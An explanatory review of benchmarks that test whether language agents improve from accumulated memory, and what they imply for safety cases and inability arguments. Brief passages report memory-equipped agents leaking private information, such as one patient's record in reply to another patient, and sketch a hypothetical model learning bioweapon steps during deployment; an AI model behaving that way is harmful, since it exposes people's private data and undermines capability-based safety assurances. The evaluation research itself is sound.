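# Design lessons from lifelong-learning and long-term-memory benchmarks for language agents

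## What do these benchmarks test, and why do safety assessors need them?

Lifelong-learning and long-term-memory benchmarks test whether a language-model agent works better because of what it has done before. An *agent* is a language model plus the software that lets it act through tools over many steps, for instance by running commands, querying a database or sending email. Most agent benchmarks score the agent on one task, then erase everything before the next. Lifelong-learning benchmarks keep some or all of the agent's experience between tasks. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes lifelong learning as a system's ability to take in new knowledge and keep it without losing the old.

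Researchers build these benchmarks mostly to find out which memory designs make agents more useful. Safety assessors need them because companies now run agents that keep their memory for weeks or months, while the usual evidence that a system is too weak to do serious harm comes from agents that began every task with no memory.

### One agent and forty questions

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built one of their tests around an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The agent has to answer forty questions about it, and nobody describes the tables in advance. Column names are cryptic abbreviations. Prices are whole cents in the electronics data and dollars elsewhere. For each question the agent may run up to fifteen exploratory queries, and a correct answer earns more the fewer it uses. Question 8 asks how many verified purchases the electronics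 data contain. An agent that found out earlier that electronics reviews sit in a table named `g2_reviews`, and that the column `vrf` marks verified purchases, can answer after a single query. An agent with no record of the earlier questions needs two or three. (These counts come from the benchmark's worked example and are not measured averages.)

The forty questions are a *task stream*, a sequence of tasks that the same agent works through in order. The agent's *accumulated state* is everything it carries over from earlier tasks: conversation history, notes, stored skills, files and, in some systems, changed model weights. State is worth carrying over only if the tasks have *shared structure*, meaning facts or procedures common to several of them. In this example, the shared structure is the table names and price conventions.

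In a *stateful run*, the agent keeps its accumulated state from task to task. The control is a *stateless run*, in which the same agent starts every task with nothing carried over. Asawa and colleagues write the stateless agent as π(xₜ), where xₜ is the current task, and the stateful agent as π(xₜ, Hₜ₋₁), where Hₜ₋₁ is the history of earlier tasks and rewards. The *gain* is the stateful score minus the matching stateless score. The *headroom* is the highest possible score minus the stateless score, so when headroom is small, even useful memory can add little to the score.

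Without a memoryless agent as a control, assessors can reach badly wrong conclusions about how memory affects safety. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, covering January 2000 to August 2001. They counted unsafe replies, such as leaks of private information. The total rose steadily for the agent with memory, but it also rose for the agent without memory, because Enron was sliding towards collapse and its emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. An assessor who tested only the agent with memory would have attributed the whole rise to memory.

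Al-Tawaha and colleagues addressed this with a *warm start*, which means testing an agent that already has accumulated state. (The database test uses a *cold start*, in which the agent begins question 1 with no accumulated state.) They built the agent's memory from the first ℓ interactions of a stream, froze a copy, and gave that copy a fixed set of requests. They repeated this for several values of ℓ and wrote nothing from the fixed requests back into memory. Because the requests are always the same, a change in the results can no longer be due to a change in the incoming mail.

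After question 20 of the database test, the designers alter the database. This is *drift*, a change in the environment that makes some earlier knowledge wrong. One alteration adds a column of updated prices to the electronics data but keeps the old price column. A query that gave the right price on question 15 still runs on question 25, but it returns an outdated price without an error message. Zheng and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the stability-plasticity dilemma, in which a system adapts badly if it holds on to everything but tends to forget if it adapts readily.

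Every such test also has a *reset rule*, which determines what the test wipes between tasks and what it keeps. "Stateful" can refer to quite different rules. In the coding tasks of Continual Learning Bench, each bug comes in a fresh copy of the workspace, so only the agent's own record of earlier bugs survives. In its sales-forecasting tasks, the working folder also survives, including any program or trained model the agent saved there.

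The *horizon* is how long a test runs, measured in tasks, steps, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or time. A horizon means little without its unit. A test with forty database questions and up to fifteen exploratory queries per question allows at most 600 queries. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) also stopped at forty tasks per session, but its tasks were repairs to large code repositories, and the history in some sessions reached 900,000 tokens.

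### Where the experience goes

The simplest way to store history is to leave earlier conversation and tool results in the model's context, the text that the model reads before each action. An agent that does this and has no separate memory system is a *full-history baseline*. Contexts have a maximum size, so on a long enough run the software has to summarise or drop part of the history.

Notes are text that an agent writes for its own later use. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, lets Claude models create, read, update and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions. Retrieval systems automate more of this work. Mem0, one of the systems Asawa and colleagues tested, extracts short memories at every step and fetches the most relevant ones for the next step. In their set-up, it fetched ten memories at a time.

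A *skill library* is a store of reusable procedures, written as code or instructions, that an agent creates and later retrieves. Agents sometimes start building something similar without being asked. In one session that Froger and colleagues recorded, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed on disk and was reused in later tasks with the same limit. Across 1,574 runs with three models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro), tasks that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for tasks that used scripts that checked whether they had fetched every record. The comparison is observational, so harder tasks may account for some of the difference.

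Finally, a system can update the model's weights. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, put all these stores into one expression for the agent at step t:

Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

Θ stands for the model's parameters, M for memory and context, T for tools and skills, and W for workflows, including how work is routed among several agents. After release, Θ typically stays fixed while the other three may change, so an assessor who checks only that a deployed agent still runs on the model that passed the tests could miss those changes.

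Surveys classify memory stores in other ways. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) separates token-level memory, whose discrete units one can access and modify individually, from parametric memory in the model's weights and latent memory in its hidden states. This division is the practical one for assessors because people can read, copy or delete a note far more easily than something spread across weights. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) also orders memory by abstraction, from stored cases to strategies to skills.

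Memory stores also change while the agent is idle. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes "dreaming", a process that reorganises an agent's memory and corrects mistakes in it. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a Chinese news report on that work, gives figures for several Claude models playing *Pokémon Red*. Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files in 10,000 steps, many of them soon out of date, and won one badge. Fable 5 kept nine files of plans and verified rules, and won four badges. Opus 5.5 finished the game. These models differ in much more than note-taking, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of tidier notes. They suggest, however, that memory results from one generation of models may not hold for the next. According to the same report, Sonnet 4.6 stored unverified guesses on the database questions, while Opus 5 stored rules it had checked.

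### Three families of test

Task-stream tests, such as the forty questions, score the agent on each task in a sequence to see whether earlier tasks improve its performance on later ones. Continual Learning Bench uses tasks that its designers wrote to share structure, whereas Froger and colleagues built their streams from tasks in existing benchmarks.

In some benchmarks, an agent receives a long conversation history and must answer questions that depend on it. Asawa and colleagues list LoCoMo, LongHealth and MemoryBench among these benchmarks and say that they measure fidelity of recall.

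Tests of open-ended skill acquisition measure how far an agent progresses in a world such as the game Minecraft, where it can build a library of skills and use simple ones to reach harder goals.

### The argument from inability

Before releasing a system, a developer may have to make a *safety case*, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A safety case can include an *inability argument*, which is the argument that the system is safe because it cannot do a specified dangerous thing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies this kind of argument to cyberattacks and calls it the simplest and best understood. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a version based on evidence that the system does not cross capability red lines.

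The claim has to hold without any safeguards. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives sample wording that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", which includes using it for weeks of ordinary work.

Clymer and colleagues describe the usual steps. A red team, a group that plays the part of an attacker, lists the ways the system or its users could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies. Developers train the system on demonstrations of the proxy tasks and check that it still fails. The argument also requires that systems remain incapable "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window", the period in which they will operate.

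A capability test that begins every task with a fresh agent gives almost no support to that last premise, because it does not measure what the agent can do after weeks of use. Clymer and colleagues illustrated the problem in 2024 with a model that trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors while deployed and infers steps towards a biological weapon that it did not previously know. That model learns by updating its weights, but agents in 2026 have an easier way to learn. In the design that Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) recommends to developers, an agent sleeps until an event wakes it, does its work, and writes to a store that carries over to the next run, so experience accumulates without anyone retraining the model. Yet most evaluations still score each session without reference to what the agent remembered or forgot from earlier ones, according to *Your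 Agents Are Aging Too* (2026).

The training step covers the gap better for general skills than for facts that exist only where the agent works, such as the layout of one company's network. If a model fails the proxy task after training on human demonstrations, a page of notes seems unlikely to give it the missing skill, although Clymer and colleagues concede that researchers do not understand well when such training brings out a hidden capability. But demonstrations from before release cannot contain facts found only where the agent works. The database questions test the harmless equivalent of those facts.

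Froger and colleagues (November 2026) found mixed evidence on whether carried state changes what agents can do. On coding tasks with a fresh start, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro scored between 50.4% and 53.8%. In persistent sessions, across coding and personal-assistant tasks, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two points of their fresh-start averages, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. Persistence also did not much change the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of several attempts. That share is more relevant to an inability argument, because a single success can be enough to refute one. These results show no sign of agents gaining new abilities, but the tasks were ordinary ones that an agent could solve in isolation, and the earlier tasks were not designed to teach anything useful for the later ones.

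Carried state can also affect how safely an agent behaves, as well as what it can do. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that agents with memory produced unsafe replies that the same model without memory did not, and that the rate of these replies rose as memory grew, with no attacker involved. In one of their illustrations, an office assistant at a medical practice answers a diabetic patient's question with details from another diabetic patient's record. Many of the test requests had already caused trouble in a pilot run, so the rates are not estimates of how often this happens in practice. In a random sample of requests, the rate was lower but also rose as memory grew.

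### Informative tests and good proxies

A test is *informative* if its result would differ between an agent that gains a capability from experience and one that does not. Many task sequences are not informative. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) gives the example of a series of mathematics competition problems. Solving one is no reason to expect success on the next, so an agent that learns could finish with the same score as one that does not. A test with little headroom is also uninformative. If an agent that starts each task fresh already scores close to the maximum, keeping its memory between tasks cannot raise the score much, however good that memory is.

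A test is a *good proxy* if its conditions match deployment in the respects that affect the score. Whether the reviews in the database concern guitars or staplers probably doesn't matter, but the amount of raw history in the context does. When Froger and colleagues enlarged the context from 200,000 to a million tokens on the coding stream, all three models did worse. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that their streams, at tens of tasks, are shorter than the longest deployments practitioners may care about.

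The two standards often conflict. The database questions are designed to be informative, because the table names help only an agent that has retained them, but forty questions with one migration poorly represent months of work. The sessions in *No Reset* are closer to real use, with ordinary tasks and an uncurated history. A flat score there is harder to interpret, because the agent may have failed to learn or may have had little worth learning, and only a failure to learn supports an argument from inability.

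## How is a stream of related tasks built?

The easiest way to build a task stream is to take an existing benchmark and stop resetting the agent between tasks. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this with six benchmarks, covering app automation, function calling, web research, expert academic questions, software bugs and telecoms support. It drew 50 tasks from each and tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 with five different memory systems. When the agent kept a separate memory for each benchmark, the average gain was 1.37 percentage points, less than the two points that one task is worth in a set of 50. In 11 of 45 runs, the agent with memory did worse than the same model without it.

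An agent learns little from a stream of ordinary benchmark tasks because designers choose those tasks to be varied and independent. They want variety because a near-duplicate costs money to run and adds almost no information about the model. They want independence so that the score doesn't depend on the order of the tasks. Both aims are sensible for an agent that starts fresh each time, but they leave little worth carrying from one task to the next. *Harness the Memory* (2026), a comparison of memory systems, describes the 148 problems in the coding benchmark BigCodeBench-Hard as independent, and notes that no benchmark in its main suite makes later sessions depend on memory the agent wrote in earlier ones.

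In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested individual memories by giving the model gpt-oss-120b the same task with and without one stored memory, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. Memories of earlier work had no measurable effect on SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) or SciCode (scientific programming), even when unabridged. The SWE-bench comparison had only 40 usable pairs, so it could have missed a small effect.

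### Generating tasks from skills

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *LifelongAgentBench*, took a different approach in May 2025. They listed the skills they wanted an agent to reuse and then generated tasks that needed them. The benchmark has three environments:

- **Database.** The agent queries and edits tables in MySQL. There are 22 skills, such as sorting by one column or nesting one query inside another.
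- **Operating system.** The agent runs Bash commands on an Ubuntu machine. There are 29 skills, each a single command such as `grep` or `chmod`.
- **Knowledge graph.** The agent answers questions from a store of linked facts, using seven actions such as listing an entity's relations or intersecting two sets.

To make a database task, the designers sample a set of skills, favouring those that have appeared least often so far. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, then writes an SQL query that uses them. The designers run the query on synthetic data and discard the task if the result is invalid or inconsistent. They kept 500 of 1,306 candidates and required every skill to appear at least 20 times, since an agent gains nothing from learning a skill that appears only once in a stream.

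They also used DeepSeek-R1 to generate the 500 operating-system tasks, each of which needs 9 to 12 commands. They adapted 396 knowledge-graph questions from the existing GrailQA dataset, because questions written entirely by a language model often had little practical relevance.

LifelongAgentBench gives the agent tasks one at a time in a fixed order. Earlier agent benchmarks such as WebArena and AgentBench recommend running tasks in parallel to save time, but then nobody controls which tasks the agent has finished when it starts another. LifelongAgentBench also wipes the tables or the whole machine after each task, so the agent carries forward only a record of its earlier attempts.

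Software grades query tasks by comparing the agent's answers with known answers. It checks database edits by comparing a hash, a short code computed from the database's contents, with the expected hash. For Bash tasks, it runs a script that returns 0 if the machine is in the right state. The designers also reviewed 10% of the tasks by hand. Accurate grading matters more in a stream than in an ordinary benchmark because this agent stores only its successes. If the software wrongly passes an attempt, the mistake becomes an example for later tasks.

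### What replaying past successes achieved

The main memory method in LifelongAgentBench is *experience replay*, which places the agent's most recent successful attempts in its prompt. Zheng and colleagues varied the number of attempts from 0, which is the stateless run, to 64. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Model and environment | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
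| Llama-3.1-8B, database | 19 | 41 | 73 | 75 | 77 | 78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, operating system | 43 | 46 | 50 | 50 | 42 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge graph | 28 | 35 | 33 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B, database | 81 | 83 | 86 | 88 | 88 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, database | 82 | 77 | 71 | 72 | 74 | – |
| QwQ-32B, database | 29 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 31 | – |

A dash means that the test machine ran out of memory, not that the agent failed.

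Llama-3.1-8B gained 59 points on the database tasks, 54 of them with the first four examples. Four examples seem too few to teach 22 skills. Part of the gain may come from showing the model a complete, correctly formatted attempt, since Zheng and colleagues list format violations among the common failures. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of about the same size, scored 74% on these tasks with no examples.

On the operating-system tasks, the same Llama model peaked at 50% and fell to 42% with 32 examples, just below where it started. Attempts at these tasks are longer, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant material and the length of the input. Their remedy, *group self-consistency*, splits the examples into groups, gets a prediction from the model with each group, and takes a majority vote among the predictions. In a separate set of database runs with 16 examples, splitting them into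 16 groups raised Llama-3.1-8B from 61% to 75% and cut the average input from 17,874 tokens to 2,888.

A model's starting score limits how much replay can improve it, but doesn't determine how much it will improve. Qwen2.5-32B started at 82%, which left 18 points of headroom, and replay never improved its score. Llama-3.1-70B had almost the same headroom and gained 9 points, while QwQ-32B had 71 points of headroom and gained at most 2. Even with plenty of headroom, a flat result applies only to the model tested and the way it used its past experience.

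These are small models from 2024 and early 2025. Current frontier models would probably have much less headroom on the database tasks.

The paper also breaks down the database results by difficulty, but those figures come from different runs, because the stateless scores are 70% on easy tasks, 56% on medium and 49% on hard, and no mixture of these can average 19%. In that breakdown, eight examples raised the score by 13 points on hard tasks and 5 points on easy ones. In the knowledge-graph breakdown, the easier questions gained more. Sixteen examples raised the score on two-step questions from 48% to 84%, while the score on eight-step questions stayed at 8%. So harder tasks do not reliably benefit more from experience.

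### Measuring how related two tasks are

Because every task in LifelongAgentBench has a list of skills, its designers can calculate how related any two tasks are. For tasks m and n, let aₘ be the share of m's skills that n also uses, and aₙ the share of n's skills that m also uses. Relatedness is the harmonic mean of the two shares:

a(m, n) = 2aₘaₙ / (aₘ + aₙ)

Suppose one task uses four skills, another uses six, and they share three. The shared skills are 3/4 of the first task's skills and 3/6 of the second's, and the harmonic mean of these fractions is 0.6. The formula simplifies to twice the number of shared skills divided by the sum of the two tasks' skill counts, here 6/10. Two tasks with identical skills score 1.

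The measure is easy to compute, but it doesn't account for task order. If one task needs two skills and another needs those two plus six more, the pair scores 0.4 in either order. Yet an agent that does the larger task first has practised every skill the smaller one needs, while an agent that does the smaller task first has practised only a quarter of the skills the larger one needs. The measure also counts skills that the model had before the test. Two tasks that both need a simple `SELECT` statement look related, but a model that already writes SQL well learns nothing from the overlap.

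Benchmarks without skill lists need another way to judge how related their tasks are. *Evo-Memory* (2025) uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. It measures the average distance between each task's embedding and the centre of its dataset, and treats a smaller distance as greater similarity. Its memory system, ReMem, helped more on datasets with similar tasks, with a correlation of 0.717 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.563 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, success on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, was 50% for an agent that only kept its history and 92% with ReMem. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, the score fell from 23% to 13%.

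I would not lean heavily on those correlations, because they rest on about ten datasets.

ALFWorld and the other datasets with large gains are also multi-step environments, while the mathematics problems take a single answer, so similarity is not the only difference between them.

Embeddings can also miss important relationships between tasks. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *LifeMem* that tasks in different environments may share a workflow even though their wording and available actions differ. Their system groups past attempts by workflow and writes skills from each group. Across ten environments with GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 44.1, against 39.2 for Synapse, which retrieves relevant past attempts without writing skills. The two systems differ in more than the grouping, so the comparison doesn't show how much the grouping contributed.

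The most direct measure of relatedness is whether an earlier experience contains what a later task needs. Yang and colleagues applied this measure to records of web-page visits. They called a record "answer-bearing" for a question if the benchmark's scorer would find the correct answer in it and few other records contained that answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these records improved scores by 0.33 more on those questions than on control questions of the same general type (95% interval 0.21 to 0.46), so sharing a task type was not enough to produce the same benefit. The test covers factual recall in a single reply, and the result may not carry over to procedures.

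### Compositional and naive streams

In a *compositional stream*, parts of earlier solutions are useful in later tasks. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) builds one from simulated housework. An agent starts with basic tasks, such as putting a cup on the table, and later meets advanced ones, such as tidying a room by shelving a book, closing a cabinet and switching off a lamp. If it has learned from the basic tasks, it should be able to recombine what it knows to do the advanced ones.

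*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares compositional streams, in which tasks share reusable material, with *naive streams*, which offer no guarantee that anything from one task will help with another. The reusable material can be part of a solution, a piece of evidence or a workflow. The tasks cover coding, deep research, and language understanding and reasoning. Compositional streams separated memory designs by *plasticity*, the ability to benefit from new experience, more clearly than naive streams, which did little to distinguish the designs.

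Some rough arithmetic explains why. Let p be the share of tasks for which useful earlier experience exists, r the chance that the memory system supplies it, b the benefit when it does, and h the average harm from irrelevant memories. Then:

gain ≈ p × r × b − h

A better memory system mainly raises r. If p is close to zero, even a large improvement in r barely changes the gain, and what remains is mostly h. This fits another AgentCL finding, that on naive streams and on tasks held out of the stream, gains were often limited and memory sometimes made the agent worse.

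Shu and colleagues built MemProbe to find out which parts of a memory design matter. It stores past interactions, insights and skills, and filters out unreliable experiences during consolidation. The filter matters in a compositional stream because a faulty early solution can spoil every later task that reuses it.

Raw scores from compositional and naive streams are not comparable. In Shu and colleagues' tests, the best listed coding accuracy is 66.7% on a compositional stream and 44.5% on a naive one. This 22-point difference cannot be attributed to memory, because the tasks may be easier in the compositional stream. Only a stateless run on each stream can show whether they are.

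The AgentStream results are also consistent with the arithmetic. With Claude Opus 4.7, the five memory systems scored within 0.9 points of one another. Yan and colleagues conclude that stronger models are less sensitive to the choice of memory system, but a stream with little to reuse would produce the same pattern. With GPT-5.4, the spread was 5.3 points. Much of it came from A-Mem's lead on the telecoms tasks, where its score in one setting varied by ±36 points across three task orders.

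In a compositional stream, an agent that fails the early tasks has nothing reliable to reuse in later ones. This problem is most severe in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), whose main setting requires agents to pass each level to unlock the next. A low score there could mean that the agent learned badly or that it was too weak to reach the tasks where learning would have helped. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) offers a way to separate these two explanations. The puzzles in its ARC-AGI Stream have known concepts and solutions, so researchers can feed correct solutions into the agent's memory, or let the agent learn from its own attempts, and compare the results.

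Designers can also mix several families of related tasks in one stream to see how learning from one family affects the others. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) uses 12 rounds of code repair with recurring families, and measures performance on both the family the agent is working on and the others. When the proposed skills and the decisions to accept them were held fixed, changing which tasks could retrieve a skill turned an overall improvement into a loss.

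### Does built-in relatedness exaggerate learning?

When a designer fills a stream with reusable material, any benefit agents get from it partly reflects how the stream was built. This is a fair criticism of LifelongAgentBench. Zheng and colleagues left out Bash tasks of eight commands or fewer after preliminary tests showed that replay hardly helped with them, so the rise from 43% to 50% comes from tasks selected partly because memory seemed to help there. Their sampling also makes rare skills recur more often than they might in ordinary work.

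Froger and colleagues argue that streams written to reward learning cannot show whether keeping a session open helps or hurts on standard tasks. This objection applies to Continual Learning Bench, whose designers look for hidden structure that an agent can discover over a series of tasks but not from a single task.

A purpose-built stream will give too high a figure if the assessor wants to predict how much a typical customer's agent will improve over a month, which requires a realistic p. But an inability argument requires something closer to an upper bound, because it has to hold even for a user whose tasks happen to be closely related. For example, someone who spent weeks using an agent against one company's network would give it a highly related stream without trying to.

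Yang and colleagues found that an ordinary retrieval system placed 40% of the answer-bearing records among its top ten results, and that such a record raised the score by about 0.33. Assuming irrelevant records did no harm, the same agent would gain about 13 points (1 × 0.4 × 0.33) if every question had an answer-bearing record, but less than one point if only one question in twenty did.

Even the higher figure is not an upper bound. Perfect retrieval would raise the 13 points to 33 with no change to the model, and a determined user could choose early tasks that teach what the later ones need. A compositional stream gives a high estimate for one agent with one memory system. But if an agent with room to improve solves the early tasks and gains nothing on such a stream, that is much better evidence of inability than a flat score on a naive stream.

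Ordinary tasks can also be related. Froger and colleagues grouped their coding tasks by repository and put them in the order of the project's history, so an agent kept returning to the same code. All three models inspected 24% to 32% fewer files than when they started fresh, and made their first edit sooner. The success rates of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. Both had evidently retained something useful about the code, but it saved them work on tasks they could already do, so a test that recorded only success would not have shown this benefit.

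## What do tests with long conversation histories measure?

Tests with long conversation histories measure how well an agent finds and combines stored information. The agent answers questions about a record of past *sessions*, which are separate conversations that may be days or weeks apart. It usually took no part in those conversations, and its answers have no consequences, so the score doesn't show whether the agent's work improves with experience.

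### How designers make a history

Collecting months of real conversations is expensive and raises privacy problems, so designers usually generate them with language models. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) describes BEAM, a benchmark of 100 conversations made this way. A model first writes a plan with a fictional user, a storyline and dates. A second pass adds points that later questions will need, such as a fact that changes or two statements that contradict each other. Models then write both sides of the conversation. GPT-4.1-mini drafts questions and answers from the plan, and a human reviewer keeps the valid ones. Each point in the plan is linked to the messages about it, so the designers know which messages contain the evidence for an answer.

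Suppose a user says in session 12 that their monthly grocery budget is $400, and in session 60 lowers it to $300. In sessions 61, 70 and 84 they mention spending $90, $70 and $60 on groceries that month. In session 90 they ask how much they have left. The correct answer is $80. An agent that retrieves the old budget will answer $180, and an agent that misses the last purchase will answer $140. The agent has to find the new budget and all three purchases, which are in four different sessions, ignore the old budget, which looks just as relevant, and do the subtraction.

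A program could check a bare number, but agents often reply in sentences, and many wordings may be acceptable. Most designers therefore use a *judge*, a second language model that receives the question, the correct answer and the agent's reply, and marks the reply as right or wrong.

### Longer histories and harder questions

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, whose conversations average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens over up to 32 sessions. *AMA* (2026) tests a memory system on ten of these conversations with 1,540 questions. Of these, 841 need a single retrieval, 282 combine several facts, 321 concern time, and 96 draw on general knowledge. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes LoCoMo as 50 conversations averaging 9,209 tokens. At least two versions seem to exist, so two LoCoMo scores may not come from the same test.

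*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 500 questions about conversations between a user and an assistant. They test five abilities: extracting information, reasoning across sessions, reasoning about time, handling updated facts, and declining to answer when the history contains no answer. Each question has its own history, which is about 115,000 tokens long in the shorter version and about 1.5 million tokens long, with 500 sessions, in the longer one. According to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), 56 of the questions are about something the assistant said earlier, which a memory system that stores only facts about the user would miss.

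A model that reads a whole history with the question in front of it can search for what it needs. An agent in use has to decide what to store before it knows what anyone will ask. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, built this condition into their benchmark, MemoryAgentBench. They cut each text into chunks of 512 or 4,096 tokens, hand them over one at a time with an instruction to memorise them, and ask questions only after the last chunk. The benchmark covers four abilities:

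- **Accurate retrieval.** The agent finds a particular passage or fact.
- **Test-time learning.** The agent picks up a new task from examples in the history, such as sorting customers' requests to a bank into 77 categories.
- **Long-range understanding.** The agent uses the text as a whole, for instance to summarise a novel.
- **Selective forgetting.** The agent discards a fact when a later one contradicts it.

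With GPT-4o-mini as the model, five of the twelve retrieval systems beat the full-history baseline at finding passages. The best, HippoRAG-v2, averaged 65.1%, compared with 49.2% for the baseline. None of the twelve beat the baseline at sorting sentences into categories. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on that task with the history in its context, 78.0% with the best retrieval system and 32.4% with Mem0. Learning a classification scheme may require seeing many examples at once, and retrieval returns just a few relevant pieces.

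No system scored above 7% on selective forgetting when questions required combining several facts and the history was 262,000 tokens long, even though the instructions explained that newer facts have larger serial numbers. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 80% with a history of 6,000 tokens and 14% with 32,000, so the questions were answerable and the longer history caused most of the failures. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

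BEAM extends the conversation history to 10 million tokens and tests ten abilities. Human annotators break each ideal answer into small points, and for most abilities a judge awards 0, 0.5 or 1 for each point. With the history in context, Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.24 at 100,000 tokens, 0.26 at a million and 0.10 at 10 million. None of the models tested could fit 10 million tokens in context, so at that length each was given only the most recent part. Retrieving the five most relevant exchanges instead raised Llama's score at 10 million tokens to 0.25.

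An average over ten abilities can hide large differences between them. No model or method scored above 0.06 on resolving contradictions at any conversation length. At 10 million tokens, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.05 on abstention with recent history in context and 0.70 with retrieval. An agent that declined every question would get full marks for abstention, so a good average may come partly from declining to answer.

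### Facts that go out of date

The older benchmarks seldom require an agent to follow a fact through many changes. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 94% of LoCoMo questions and 85% of LongMemEval questions need evidence from at most two sessions. It introduces Memora, a benchmark that simulates ten users over a week, a month or a quarter. A quarterly history averages 1,991 sessions, and 37% of the changes to the user's information are updates or deletions. The agent has to recall facts, reason from them, or make recommendations that fit the user's current tastes.

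Memora has two kinds of grading criteria. *Presence* criteria list the current facts that a reply should contain, and *absence* criteria list the outdated facts that it should leave out. If P is the share of presence criteria that the reply meets and F the share of absence criteria that it meets, then:

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F)), where λ = n_F / (n_P + n_F)

Here n_P and n_F are the numbers of presence and absence criteria for that question. If a question has three required facts and one outdated fact, then λ = 1/4, and a reply that includes all four facts scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A grader that checked only for the required facts would give it full marks. A safety assessor may consider even 0.75 too high if the outdated fact is, for example, a permission the user has withdrawn.

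Uddin and colleagues tested models without memory systems, which read as much of the history as fit in their context, and memory systems running on the older GPT-4o-mini. On remembering, GPT-5.2 scored 25 out of 100 on the weekly histories and 23 on the quarterly ones, while the memory system A-Mem scored 72 and 41. No system scored above 11 on quarterly reasoning questions. GPT-5.2 beat every memory system on quarterly recommendations, scoring 53, possibly because many plausible suggestions earn credit and recent conversations reveal much about someone's tastes.

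For the memory systems, the penalty for outdated facts grew from an average of 18.2 points on the weekly histories to 29.5 on the quarterly ones, out of a possible 300 across the three tasks. For the plain models without extended reasoning, it shrank from 32.6 to 17.8 because old facts had dropped out of their context, along with much that was still true, and not because the models had become better at updating. Of 25 failed recommendations by the best memory system, 16 relied on a preference that the user had since abandoned. One user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent suggested a historical biography.

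### Why high scores are hard to interpret

By autumn 2026, developers were reporting near-maximum scores on the older benchmarks. *EnSIMem* (2026) reported 92.8% on LongMemEval in September. *MemStrata* (2026) reported 95% on LongMemEval and 90.91% on LoCoMo in October, using Qwen 3.8 27B, a model that can run on a local machine. Scores this high leave little room to show improvement, and they may not be due to good memory.

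LoCoMo's histories fit easily into a modern model's context, so an agent can do well without a memory system. *EnSIMem* compares systems on LoCoMo, taking its baseline figures from earlier work. The baseline that gives the model the full history scored 82.5%, while the memory systems Mem0 and Zep scored 65.3% and 61.6%. The best baseline memory system scored 86.3%, only 3.8 points above the full-history baseline.

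*Mem0* (2025) reports a 26% relative improvement over OpenAI's memory, as scored by a model judge. When it compares Mem0 with the full-history baseline, it instead emphasizes over 90% fewer tokens and much shorter waits. Both claims can be true while the full-history baseline remains more accurate. The paper comes from Mem0's developers, and a vendor that tests its own product also chooses the competitors, their settings and the judge.

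Independent tests can be unfair too. In MemoryAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini scored 42.2 overall with its history in context and 21.1 with Mem0. But to save money, Hu and colleagues gave Mem0 and Zep 4,096-token chunks on retrieval tasks where other systems received 512-token chunks. Their experiments suggest that smaller chunks improve retrieval, so the difference in chunk size may explain part of the gap.

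Repeated use of a benchmark also makes its scores less trustworthy. *MemStrata* acknowledges that its developers had used 400 of the 700 BEAM questions at the million-token length in earlier experiments. They fixed the remaining 300 as their test sample in advance, but say even this comparison was exposed to development.

Judges can accept answers that would be useless in practice. *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026) reproduces a LongMemEval judge's instructions, which include accepting a reply that "contains all the intermediate steps to get the correct answer". In the grocery example, a reply could list the right budget and all three purchases, subtract wrongly, and still pass. A reply that offered both $80 and $180 could also pass, because it contains the correct answer.

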